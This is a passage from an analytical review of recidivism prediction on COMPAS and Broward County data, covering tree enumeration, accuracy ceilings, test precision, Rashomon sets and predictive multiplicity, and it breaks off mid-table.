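Suppose ArborEnum searches for trees with a total penalty of at most 2,200, where the penalty is the number of mistakes plus a fixed amount for each leaf. The best tree starting with a cut at age 30 has a penalty of 2,260, which is 60 over the limit. Moving the cut to 31 changes the branch only for people aged 30, and each of them can lower the penalty by at most one. If there are fewer than 60 of them, every tree starting with a cut at 31 must also exceed the limit, so ArborEnum can skip that cut. The same reasoning can rule out a range of ages after one failed cut.

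On a bicycle-hire dataset with 279 possible cuts, the exact version took 23 minutes, compared with 24 hours for the fastest earlier exact method. An approximate version took a few seconds. Across 20 datasets, the best approximate versions recovered nearly all the trees.

Heile and colleagues also measured what can be missed when numerical features are divided into coarse bands. They started with no cuts on these features, then gradually added cuts and counted the near-best trees at each stage. With few cuts, the search missed many good trees and sometimes missed important features. Most of those features appeared early as cuts were added, but on some datasets new ones kept appearing until late. The number of people on whom the near-best trees disagreed took longer to stabilize.

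These results come mainly from data on subjects such as incomes, bank marketing and diamonds, so they don't measure how much coarse bands matter for the Broward data. They do suggest that coarse bands could lead researchers to wrong conclusions even when accuracy hardly changes. A feature may look useless only because its bands are too coarse. And since all the trees in the search are nearly as good as the best one, missing most of them reduces accuracy very little but can make the remaining few look like the only reasonable choices.

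### Choosing features automatically

Hand-picking features may also miss a better combination. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, 2021) proposes choosing features automatically using an infogram, a chart that scores each feature on relevance and net information. Relevance measures how much a boosted model relies on the feature, and net information measures how much information about the outcome the feature adds beyond all the others.

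To estimate net information, Mukhopadhyay fits one model with every feature and another with every feature except the one in question. Each model gives a probability to what actually happened to each person, and the score compares the two:

net information = average of log₂(probability from the full model ÷ probability from the reduced model)

Suppose a defendant reoffended, and the predicted chance of this was 60 per cent under the full model and 50 per cent under the model without prior offences. This person adds log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits, to the score for prior offences. If dropping a feature changes nobody's probability, the feature scores zero. Mukhopadhyay then rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and discards features that fall below about 0.1 on either.

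The second score helps remove features that only repeat information from others. In a simulation with 50 features, the outcome depended on only two of them, and a third was a noisy mixture of those two. The boosted model ranked the mixture among its three most important features. The infogram discarded it because it added no information beyond the other two.

The same rule can discard useful features when a count is split into bands. In the 12-feature file, four columns record whether a defendant has 0, 1, 2–3 or more than 3 prior offences. Exactly one column is true for each person, so any three determine the fourth. Each column therefore has zero net information, and a perfectly estimated infogram would discard all four, although prior offences are among the best predictors in the data.

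Automatic selection can also favour columns that reveal the outcome. Mukhopadhyay applied a version of the infogram that measures what each feature adds to sex, race and age to ProPublica's two-year file. It selected two columns, "event" and "end", and a small tree built from them was 93 per cent accurate, with an AUC of 0.92. But "end" reveals part of the outcome, as it does in the OpenML file with 16,644 rows, so the 93 per cent does not measure how well anyone can predict reoffending.

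### The 72 per cent result

In an appendix, Mukhopadhyay uses a different COMPAS file with 10,747 rows and 22 hand-picked features. Mukhopadhyay used the infogram to select a few of these features and built a small decision tree from them. The tree was 72 per cent accurate in ten-fold cross-validation, give or take 1.5 points, which is about the variation chance would produce between test groups of 1,075 people. Mukhopadhyay describes this accuracy as close to the best known for this version of the data. If the features were selected before the data was split, data from the test groups influenced the selection, but with only 22 candidates the effect would be small.

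The file comes from the online collection that Lin and colleagues used for their experiments with GOSDT. Their paper lists a COMPAS file that also has 22 features, so the two files very probably have the same source. However, Lin and colleagues report 12,382 rows, 1,635 more than this file has, and neither paper explains the difference.

Mukhopadhyay probably calls the features "binarized" by mistake. According to Lin and colleagues, 20 of the 22 features are continuous and two are categorical, and converting them all to yes-or-no form produces the 647 features in their search experiments. If the infogram used the 22 original columns, its tree could split a continuous feature at any value, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by grouping values into bands.

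The larger problem is that Mukhopadhyay does not report how many people in the file reoffended, and the figure is also missing from Lin and colleagues' summary of their datasets. Without it, 72 per cent cannot be compared with the 66 or 67 per cent that models reach on other versions. Suppose a tree correctly clears 80 per cent of non-reoffenders and correctly flags 50 per cent of reoffenders. Its accuracy depends on how common reoffending is:

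| Share who reoffend | Tree's accuracy | Majority baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66.5% | 55% | 11.5 points above |
| 36% | 69.2% | 64% | 5.2 points above |
| 27% | 71.9% | 73% | 1.1 points below |

The tree could therefore have reached 72 per cent while being no better than usual at identifying reoffenders. But if 45 per cent of the people in Mukhopadhyay's file reoffended, 72 per cent would be 17 points above the baseline and clearly better than the usual results.

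The inputs could also explain high accuracy. Neither paper lists the 22 features, and other files made from ProPublica's records include COMPAS scores, time in jail or dates that reveal part of the outcome. Comparing the model with others on the same file would not require the missing base rate, but Mukhopadhyay does not say which model has the best known result or how accurate it was.

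## What an accuracy ceiling is and whether these data show one

Logistic regression, rule lists, boosted trees and COMPAS all correctly predict whether a person will reoffend for about 65 to 68 per cent of people in the usual versions of the Broward data. One explanation is that they have reached an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach from the same features on the same population. If so, no complex model could do much better, and a court would lose little accuracy by using a simple one. But the methods might also have similar accuracy because they all lack the same information, so the similarity alone doesn't show that they have reached a ceiling.

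### The best possible prediction

Suppose 30 per cent of people with a feature profile (a combination of age, sex and record) face a new charge within two years. A model that has only those features must make the same prediction for all of them. The better prediction is "no", which is wrong for 30 per cent of them, whereas "yes" would be wrong for 70 per cent. For a profile with an 80 per cent rate, the better prediction is "yes", which is wrong for 20 per cent.

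In general, if p is the chance of reoffending given the features, the best model predicts the likelier outcome, and its error is whichever is smaller, p or 1 − p. Over the whole population,

lowest possible error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

and the accuracy ceiling is 1 minus this error. If half of a population has the 30 per cent profile and half the 80 per cent one, the lowest possible error is 25 per cent and the ceiling is 75. Statisticians call this error the Bayes error rate, which *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) defines in the same way for any number of outcomes. Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2020), in *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs*, prove that a classifier is optimal for a dataset only if it predicts the likeliest outcome for every profile, whichever features it uses.

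An accuracy ceiling applies to a particular set of features. Adding a feature can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because a model doesn't have to use it. If half of the people with the 30 per cent profile have steady work and reoffend at 5 per cent, while the other half reoffend at 55 per cent, knowing who has steady work cuts the error for that profile from 30 to 25 per cent. The ceiling for everything in the Broward records is therefore at least as high as that for age and priors alone, and the questionnaire answers missing from the file could raise it.

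The outcome itself may also be predictable only up to a limit. Even someone who knew every fact about a defendant on the day of scoring could not foresee a job offer, a quarrel or a police patrol a year later. Nobody can measure this limit directly, because nobody has all the facts.

Any such ceiling is an average over everyone, and some people are easier to predict than others. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) applies a method to COMPAS data that leaves some cases undecided. The error on the remaining cases can then be lower than the lowest possible error for the whole population. In the example above, a model that made predictions only for people with the 80 per cent profile would be right 80 per cent of the time, five percentage points above the overall ceiling. A court would still need another way to decide the cases the model left out.

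### Identical profiles with different outcomes

Nobody knows the true p for each profile, but anyone with the data can count outcomes. Suppose 100 people share a profile and 40 of them reoffended. A model that predicts "no" for this profile makes 40 mistakes, and one that predicts "yes" makes 60, so every model makes at least 40. The prediction for one profile doesn't restrict the prediction for another, so these minimums add up:

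lowest possible error on the data = sum over profiles of the smaller outcome group ÷ number of people

This is the equivalent-points bound. Angelino and colleagues prove it for rule lists, *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) applies it to trees, and Lin and colleagues extend it to other measures, including the AUC. The reasoning does not depend on the form of the model, so the same limit applies to a random forest or a neural network with the same features.

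With the bound, CORELS needed about a minute to prove its rule list optimal on the Broward data. Without it, Angelino and colleagues had to stop the searches after more than two hours, when memory use had reached about 250 gigabytes. On records of New York police stops, removing the bound made the search only about four times slower.

The CORELS paper reports how much time the equivalent-points bound saves but not the accuracy limit it implies. That limit can be worked out from a result in another paper. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) measures the share of people who must be removed from a dataset before no two people with nearly identical features have different outcomes. For 6,907 people in the Broward data, described by 12 hand-set yes-or-no features, that share was 32 per cent. With such features,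 removing the fewest people means removing the smaller outcome group from every profile, so the 32 per cent is the equivalent-points bound, although the paper does not use that name. No model limited to those 12 features can be more than about 68 per cent accurate on these people.

The 32 per cent represents about 2,200 unavoidable mistakes, and 310 of them come from a single profile, men aged 26 to 45 with no juvenile record and more than three priors. Of the 852 men with this profile, 542 reoffended and 310 did not. The bands for age and priors are wide, so finer features might separate some of the 310 from the rest.

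Moshkovitz and colleagues also tested four kinds of model on people whose data were not used to fit them. Ordinary decision trees, averaging 68 questions, were 67 per cent accurate. Two kinds of point score, averaging about five and eight terms, were 65 and 66 per cent accurate respectively. All three figures are within about three points of the limit, and the 66.5 per cent that CORELS reached with similar bands is within two. Features this coarse therefore have a calculated accuracy ceiling, which leaves a black-box model very little room to improve on a short rule list.

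### Where the bound stops being informative

The equivalent-points bound tends to make the ceiling look too high, because it chooses the best prediction for each profile after the outcomes are known. Suppose the true chance of reoffending for a profile is 50 per cent, so no model can be right more than half the time on average. If 1,000 people share the profile, nearly 500 will have the less common outcome. The bound counts those as mistakes, so it will be about right. If only two people share the profile, half the time they will have the same outcome and the bound will count no mistakes, and the other half it will count one. The average error is then 25 per cent, half the true figure. If only one person has the profile, the bound never counts a mistake.

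Rastegarpanah and colleagues give an example with four people and two features, in which one person has a positive label and three have negative ones. The best possible score is three out of four with no features or with either feature alone. With both features, everyone has a unique profile, so the best possible score is four out of four, but that score doesn't measure how well a model would do on a fifth person.

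The same thing happens in real data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) uses records of 7,043 telephone customers, about as many people as in the Broward data, to test how well models can predict who will leave the company. No more than four customers share any profile, and only 18 profiles have conflicting outcomes, so the paper puts the implied ceiling at 99.74 per cent. It treats this figure only as a sanity check. Moshkovitz and colleagues found no conflicts in eight of their 13 datasets. For one of the eight, on diabetes, the bound is 100 per cent, but the best of their four methods reached 76 per cent accuracy.

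The bound is useful for the 12-feature Broward file because the 6,907 people in it have at most 320 different profiles, an average of more than 20 people per profile. It is less useful with finer features. In McTavish and colleagues' experiment with 134 cuts, one algorithm reached 69.9 per cent accuracy on the training data, so the limit on those data is at least that high. But its trees were only 67.1 per cent accurate on new people. Finer features may raise the true ceiling, but counting identical profiles cannot show by how much.

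The true ceiling for the 12 features may also be slightly below 68 per cent, because some of the 320 profiles probably contain only a few people.

### Other ways to estimate the limit

Researchers have tried to estimate the lowest possible error from limited data since at least the 1970s, and *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* calls the task inherently difficult. One classic approach uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) cites Cover and Hart's 1967 proof that, with unlimited data, this classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible one. With enough data, the neighbour has the same chance p of reoffending as the person in question, so their outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This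 is never more than twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the best possible classifier's error rate for that person.

If such a classifier were wrong about 40 per cent of people, the lowest possible error would be between 20 and 40 per cent, so the accuracy ceiling would be between 60 and 80 per cent. A sharper version of the proof narrows that range to 60 to 72 per cent, which is still too wide to settle a dispute over one or two points. The proof also assumes unlimited data, and these data cover only a few thousand defendants.

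*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses a more direct method, averaging min(p, 1 − p) over cases for which someone can supply p, the probability of the outcome. For example, several reviewers' opinions of a conference paper give an idea of its chance of acceptance. The COMPAS data contain only one two-year outcome for each defendant, so they don't provide p.

Even repeated judgments don't guarantee a reliable estimate of the ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) measures how close a model comes to the ceiling for labelling emotions, where 1 means the model has reached it. For the same model, the result ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimation method. The paper treats a value above 1 as a warning about the estimate, since no model can beat a true ceiling.

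McTavish and colleagues speed up their search with a rougher substitute. They take the number of mistakes a boosted model makes on a group of people as a guess at the fewest a small tree could make on that group. On the Broward data, this cut one search from 1.6 seconds to 0.08, and the trees were 67.7 per cent accurate on new people with or without the guess. The guess evidently works well for building small trees, but it does not show that the mistakes are unavoidable, because the boosted model and the tree used the same limited information.

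Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the accuracy ceiling for the full Broward records. The only calculated ceiling is 68 per cent, for predictions from 12 coarse features. The only evidence for a broader limit is that so many methods reach similar accuracy.

### From a plateau to a ceiling

The argument from that plateau has two stages:

1. Very different methods reach about the same accuracy on the Broward data.
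2. If the recorded features allowed much higher accuracy, at least one of these methods would have reached it.
3. So the recorded features do not allow much higher accuracy.
4. These features capture nearly everything useful that anyone could know about a defendant in advance.
5. So nobody could predict reoffending much more accurately.

The results support premise 1, at least to within a point or two. Premise 2 is plausible for any large pattern, since boosted trees are good at finding them. Premise 4 is much harder to defend. Julia Dressel made a similar distinction in an interview for Route Fifty's *Study*, a news article about her work with Farid. She said that repeatedly reaching about 65 per cent "suggests – though it doesn't prove" that higher accuracy might not be possible. She also suggested that the variables might not be good indicators of crime, in which case the features would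 be limiting accuracy.

Most of the methods used some of the same few facts, such as age, sex, priors, juvenile record and current charge. When ten methods reach similar accuracy with these facts, we learn little about what other facts could add. COMPAS is a partial exception, because it also uses answers about topics such as friends and drugs, and it was no more accurate. But Northpointe had already fixed the COMPAS formula, and a model fitted to those answers in Broward County might have been more accurate. Outsiders cannot check this without the answers.

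Studies of other populations often report higher accuracy. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of recidivism studies, gives a median of 81 per cent. But accuracy depends partly on how many people reoffend. Where 19 per cent do, predicting "no" for everyone is 81 per cent accurate, so the higher figure does not show that the models in those studies were better. The review's median AUC is 0.74, only slightly above the 0.70 to 0.72 in the Broward studies.

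The sample size also weakens premise 2. Suppose that an unusual combination of age and record identifies 2 per cent of defendants, about 138 of 6,907, and that 65 per cent of them reoffend although most models predict "no". Changing the prediction to "yes" would correct 90 mistakes and create 48, a net gain of 42 people, or 0.6 points. A flexible model could easily miss this pattern with so few examples, and a dozen such patterns would add up to about seven points. Fitting the same model to 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 people would help check this. If its accuracy on new people were still rising at 5,000, the data would not yet have shown a ceiling.

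Errors in the recorded outcome cause a different problem. Suppose 70 of the 100 people with some profile commit a new crime, but police catch and prosecutors charge only 60 per cent of those 70. The records then show 42 reoffenders and 58 non-reoffenders. The best prediction of the record for this profile is therefore "no", even though most of these people reoffended.

Random errors also lower measured accuracy. If a model is right about 75 per cent of people's behaviour, and the record is wrong about a random 15 per cent of people, the model will match the record for

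0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5 per cent

of them. This is close to the best results on the Broward data, although nobody knows the true error rate. ProPublica's matching by name and birth date attached the wrong record in 3.75 per cent of the cases it checked. Even if every wrong match had reversed the recorded outcome at random, correcting them would raise 67.5 per cent only to about 69. Crimes that never lead to a charge could matter much more. A ceiling on predicting charges may therefore be well below the ceiling on predicting crime.

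Finally, a model can improve in other ways while its accuracy stays the same. Take two profiles with 100 people each, where 40 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second reoffend. The most accurate prediction for both is "no", so a model that gives everyone a 30 per cent risk is as accurate as one that gives each profile its actual rate. But the first model has an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.62 for the second. It is also poorly calibrated within each profile, because its predicted risk is ten percentage points off the actual rate.

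Lin, Jung and colleagues call accuracy "too coarse a measure" to show how much the extra risk factors in the LSI-R data improved prediction. A plateau in accuracy on the Broward data could hide similar gains.

### How small a difference the tests can detect

The evidence that methods tie is only as good as the precision of the tests. In the CORELS experiment, each test group had about 692 people, and the rule lists were 66.5 per cent accurate on average. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, for one group is

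√(0.665 × 0.335 ÷ 692) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The actual results varied between groups by the same amount, so chance in who landed in each group is enough to explain the variation. With all 6,907 people, the standard error falls to about 0.57 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 points either way, from 65.4 to 67.6 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably slightly larger, because the rule list itself varies with the training data.

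Luck can affect a model's accuracy on a single test group, as two small trees printed by McTavish and colleagues show. GOSDT and DL8.5 each found a tree that was 68.3 per cent accurate on the training data. On the test group of about 1,380 people, these trees were 68.9 and 69.5 per cent accurate. Both did better on new people than on the people they were fitted to, which must be partly luck, and the difference between their test results is only about eight people.

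A paired comparison, which checks two models' predictions person by person, can detect smaller differences. If a test group happens to be easy to predict, both models benefit, and this shared luck cancels out. The people about whom both models are right, or both wrong, have no effect on the difference. For two models of similar accuracy,

standard error of the difference ≈ √(share of people on whom they disagree ÷ number of people)

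*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a model that was nearly as accurate as the best one on a version of the COMPAS data but gave the opposite prediction for 17 per cent of people. That is a realistic rate of disagreement, and among 6,907 people it would mean about 1,174 disagreements. If the two models were equally good, each would be right in about half of these cases, and chance would typically put one ahead by about 34 people, or half a percentage point of accuracy.

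The table shows how large a difference in accuracy has to be before it falls outside the 95 per cent range of chance.

| Comparison | 692 people | 6,907 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each model tested on a separate sample of this size | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Same people, models disagree on 17% | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Same people, models disagree on 5% | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |

CORELS predicted correctly for about 35 more people than COMPAS, out of 6,907. Chance could plausibly explain that difference unless the two disagreed about fewer than about 320 people, or 5 per cent. Readers can't work out how often two models disagree from their average accuracies, so researchers would need to publish the individual predictions or the number of disagreements.

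Even a paired test on all 6,907 people could miss a small advantage for a complex model. If the models disagreed on 17 per cent of people and the complex one was one percentage point more accurate, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. To have the same chance of detecting a half-point advantage, researchers would need about 27,000 people.

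## Why many different models score the same

Many methods may tie on the Broward data because many different models fit the data almost equally well, and each method finds one of them. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the CORELS and GOSDT papers, has worked with several co-authors to develop this idea into a theory. They argue that when near-best models are common, a simple one is probably among them, and that noisy outcomes make near-best models more common. Having many good models also means that two equally accurate ones can make opposite predictions about the same defendant.

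### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small margin of the best. A model belongs to it if

model's error ≤ best model's error + θ

where θ (theta) is the margin, often between one and five percentage points. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give believable but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

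Take 100 invented defendants about whom a court knows only two things:

| Age | Prior offences | People | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over | None | 25 | 7 |
| Under 25 | None | 25 | 12 |
| 25 or over | Some | 25 | 13 |
| Under 25 | Some | 25 | 18 |

A model makes one prediction for each of the four profiles, so there are 16 possible models. The best one flags everyone with priors and makes 38 mistakes. Flagging everyone who is under 25 or has priors makes 39 mistakes, and so does flagging only people who are under 25 and have priors. Flagging everyone under 25 makes 40. Each of the other 12 models makes at least 49. With a margin of two percentage points, the Rashomon set contains four of the 16 models, or 25 per cent. This share is called the Rashomon ratio.

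### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, consider a complex class of models that contains a simpler class. For example, the complex class might be all weighted sums, and the simpler one only those with a few whole-number weights. Their first theorem assumes that at least one simple model is within a margin γ (gamma) of the best complex model, measured on the whole population. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

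best simple model's training error ≤ best complex model's population error + γ + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of people in the sample. For 6,907 people and 95 per cent certainty, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption, which nobody can check because it concerns people outside the sample. The paper therefore describes conditions that would make the assumption likely to hold. For example, if the simple models were a random selection of 526 from a complex class of 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent were near-best, there would be a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one simple model was near-best.

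The paper acknowledges that real simple models are not a random selection. Real Rashomon ratios are also far smaller. Even a large ratio in the paper's experiments was only about 10⁻³⁹, so a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ models. A simple class of realistic size therefore needs models close to the good complex ones.

A second theorem assumes that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it. It also assumes that the measure of error is smooth, so models with similar outputs have similar errors. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set is guaranteed to contain more simple models.

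Both assumptions are questionable for the Broward data. Models that divide people into groups and give each group one value, as trees do, can approximate many smooth patterns, but they may need very many groups. Under one standard result the paper lists, halving the guaranteed approximation error with seven features takes 128 times as many groups, and a tree that large would no longer be simple. Accuracy is also not smooth, because moving a predicted risk from 49 to 51 per cent can turn a correct prediction into a mistake.

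In experiments, Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 datasets and estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees. When the ratio was large, the five methods' accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other, and the methods did nearly as well on new data as on the training data. The methods also had similar accuracy on some datasets with small ratios, so similar accuracy does not guarantee a large ratio.

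*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) draws a rule of thumb from these results that if many types of algorithm perform similarly, the Rashomon set may be large and a simpler model may do as well. The Broward results fit this pattern, but a five-point tolerance is too coarse to show whether a simple model loses one or two points of accuracy.

### How noise could favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job. Their argument has four steps:

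| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's errors more variable | Proved for several kinds of noise |
| More variable errors make training results a worse guide to new cases | Proved only for an upper limit on the gap |
| Analysts notice the gap and switch to simpler models | Follows from ordinary testing practice, and experiments support it |
| Near-best models make up a larger share of a simpler class | Proved for some trees under assumptions, and observed on 19 datasets |

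For the first step, the variance of a yes-or-no error is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. The variance rises from 0.09 when the error rate is 10 per cent to 0.22 when it is 33 per cent, which is about the error rate on the Broward data. For the third step, the researchers added noise to four datasets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen trees became shallower as the researchers added more noise.

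The proof of the fourth step assumes that correct predictions clearly outnumber wrong ones in each leaf of every near-best tree. With 6,907 people and a margin of one percentage point, the difference must be at least 70 people per leaf. The proof also assumes that some features are too weak to produce a near-best tree on their own. Semenova, Chen and colleagues consider both assumptions typical in practice. But a leaf where outcomes split almost evenly would violate the first assumption, and noise makes such leaves more common.

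Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set directly, by shrinking the differences between models. If a random 10 per cent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a model's measured error rises from 30 to 34 per cent, while a worse model's rises from 35 to 38 per cent. The gap between them falls from five points to four, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best one.

In an experiment on 12 datasets, Semenova, Chen and colleagues randomly flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes and found that the number of near-best trees rose with noise on average. Even without added noise, COMPAS and other noisy datasets had more near-best trees than cleaner ones. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

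*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that noise favours simpler models even when a complex process produced the data, because a complex model is more likely to fit the noise. This depends on the sample size, because the limit in the second step tightens as the sample grows. A complex model that overfits data on 7,000 defendants might capture real patterns in data on 700,000.

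### Counting near-best trees

For small trees, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. McTavish, Boner and colleagues did this in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) for the 6,907-person version of the Broward data, using seven features converted to yes-or-no form. They allowed up to three questions on any path and scored each tree by its error plus 0.01 per leaf. They kept every tree whose score was within 0.02 of the best. A tree could qualify with two more leaves than the best tree and the same accuracy, or with the same number of leaves and accuracy two percentage points lower.

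| What they counted | Average over five training sets |
|---|---|
| All near-best trees | 12,785 |
| Trees without a pointless last question | 3,913 |
| Trees that differ in their predictions | 2,135 |

Only about one in six of the near-best trees is a distinct model. Some of the rest end with a question whose two answers lead to the same prediction. That question adds one leaf, and the margin is wide enough to allow it. Others have the same questions in a different order. For example, a tree that flags only people under 25 with more than three priors makes the same predictions whether age or priors comes first.

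Even 2,135 may be slightly too high, because the comparison treats "under 21" and "under 25" as unrelated. It could count two trees as different when they disagree only about people who are under 21 but not under 25, and no such people exist.

The near-best trees also use few features. McTavish and colleagues measured how much these trees relied on each one, and only age, prior offences and juvenile crimes had any importance.

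These counts show that thousands of trees with at most eight leaves score nearly as well as the best tree of that size. They don't include a comparison with a random forest, so they don't show whether any of these trees matches one.

Listing such sets used to take a lot of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much faster approximate method. For each possible question, PRAXIS quickly builds a good tree on each side and adds up the two trees' penalties. If the total is over the limit, it drops the question. Otherwise it searches each side for more trees.

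Suppose the limit is 2,200 and the quick trees have penalties of 1,100 on the left and 1,050 on the right. The total is 2,150, so PRAXIS keeps the question and searches for left-hand trees with a penalty of up to 1,150. If it finds one at 1,080, the limit on the right rises to 1,120. PRAXIS can miss a valid tree if a quick tree is much worse than the best available, but every tree it returns is within the limit.

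PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds to find near-best decision trees for a COMPAS file with 4,966 rows and 44 yes-or-no features, while two exact methods took 7 and 65 seconds. The search covered trees with up to five questions on a path and a total penalty within 3 per cent of the best. In tests on five resampled versions of the file, PRAXIS found every tree in the exact set. An agency that wants to compare all the near-best small trees before choosing one can now find them almost instantly on data of this size.

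### Opposite predictions for the same person

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, by Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun, defines two measures of how much predictions depend on the choice of model. Both start from a baseline, normally the most accurate model:

- Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one near-best model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single near-best model replaced the baseline.

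In the invented example above, the baseline flags everyone with priors. Two other models score within one percentage point of it. One also flags the 25 younger people without priors, and the other clears the 25 older people with priors. Ambiguity is 50 per cent, because 50 people could get a different prediction. Discrepancy is only 25 per cent, because each model changes 25 predictions.

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no prediction about a person, one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 95 per cent accurate can disagree about at most 10 per cent of people. At 67 per cent accuracy, the limit is 66 per cent. Models that predict noisy outcomes can therefore disagree about many more people.

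For each person, Marx and colleagues looked for the most accurate weighted sum that reversed the baseline's prediction. The person counted towards ambiguity if that model's training error was within one percentage point of the best. On their version of the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44 per cent. Discrepancy was 17 per cent, the figure used earlier to estimate how often two models disagree. A test on these data could easily miss a one-point difference, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the baseline.

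The result depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search:

| Data | Models compared | Share of people with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, any new arrest | All weighted sums within one point of the best | 44% |
| COMPAS, any new arrest | Near-best models among 1,100 logistic regressions | 10% |
| Eight American recidivism datasets | All weighted sums within one point of the best | 4% to 53% |
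| Prison releases in Catalonia | 78 similar point scores | About 30% |

The last row comes from *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), which fitted point scores to prison records and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The scores used quite different weights, but two chosen at random agreed on about 91 per cent of people on average. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff. The scores were roughly 65 per cent accurate, and models with that accuracy could in the worst case agree on only about 54 per cent of people.

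Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced conflict between the models' predictions. Every score had to fall when a prisoner made progress, and error rates had to be similar across groups. But they compared only the 78 models their software happened to find, while Marx and colleagues searched, for each person, for a model that gave a conflicting prediction. Searching that way in Catalonia might find conflicts for many more people.

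Ambiguity can also differ by race. For predictions of violent rearrest on the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9 per cent for black defendants and 37.2 per cent for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examined risk scores expressed as probabilities, and measured ambiguity as the share of people to whom near-best models give noticeably different risks. For any rearrest, that share was 39 per cent for black people, 49 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Hispanic people. The two studies measure different things, but they show that the most affected group can change with the outcome and the type of score.

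### Freedom to choose and arbitrary choices

Rudin and her co-authors see a large Rashomon set mainly as an opportunity. If thousands of models are about equally accurate, an agency can pick one that is short, has similar error rates across races, or never raises a person's predicted risk for completing a course. On the training data, that model is less accurate than the best one by at most the margin used to define the set.

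The freedom to choose among near-best models also makes the choice hard to justify to a defendant whom the chosen model flags but another would clear. Extra requirements may not narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues selected the near-best COMPAS models with the smallest accuracy gap between black defendants and everyone else, 102 models remained.

Choosing an interpretable model does not remove this arbitrariness. Even the rule lists that CORELS proved optimal varied with the training set. But a defendant can at least see which cutoff in a rule list determined the prediction, and challenge it.

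Marx and colleagues recommend reporting ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error. They suggest that agencies might then give people with conflicting predictions the favourable prediction, or decide not to use a model at all. Another option is to take a majority vote of all the near-best models, but checking a vote of 78 point scores by hand is much harder than checking a single score.

Singh and Castillo tested the option that favours prisoners by giving each one the lowest score from any of their 78 models. Accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with an average of 64.6 per cent for single point scores chosen for accuracy alone. But only 29 per cent of the people in the test returned to prison, so predicting that nobody would return is also about 71 per cent accurate. The false positive rate fell from 43 to 28 per cent, while the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17 to 31 per cent.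 The average of the accuracies for reoffenders and non-reoffenders rose only from 70.0 to 70.6 per cent, so the policy mostly reduced false positives by missing more reoffenders.

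## Whether the result holds on other criminal-justice data

Most of the evidence so far comes from about 7,000 people in one Florida county, too few to detect a small advantage for a complex model. Other criminal-justice datasets cover far more people. On the largest, from Kentucky, boosted trees ranked people by risk slightly better than any interpretable model and much better than a three-item point score.

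### Broward County and Kentucky

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) tests both kinds of model in Broward and Kentucky. The Broward group contains 1,954 people whom COMPAS scored before trial, limited to those for whom Wang and colleagues could also calculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a public point score that some American courts use. The Kentucky group contains 250,778 people. Both datasets have about 40 columns, mostly counts of different kinds of past charge, plus others such as age and missed court dates.

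The models predicted six outcomes (any offence, and violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour offences), each over six months and two years. In Broward County any new charge counted as reoffending, while in Kentucky a charge counted only if it led to a conviction, which makes the Kentucky outcomes depend less on whom police arrest. By these definitions, 45.5 per cent of the Broward group and 20.4 per cent of the Kentucky group reoffended within two years. Results can therefore be compared directly between models tested in the same place, but not between the two places.

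This table gives the AUCs for any offence within two years, averaged over five-fold cross-validation:

| Model | What a reader would have to check | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
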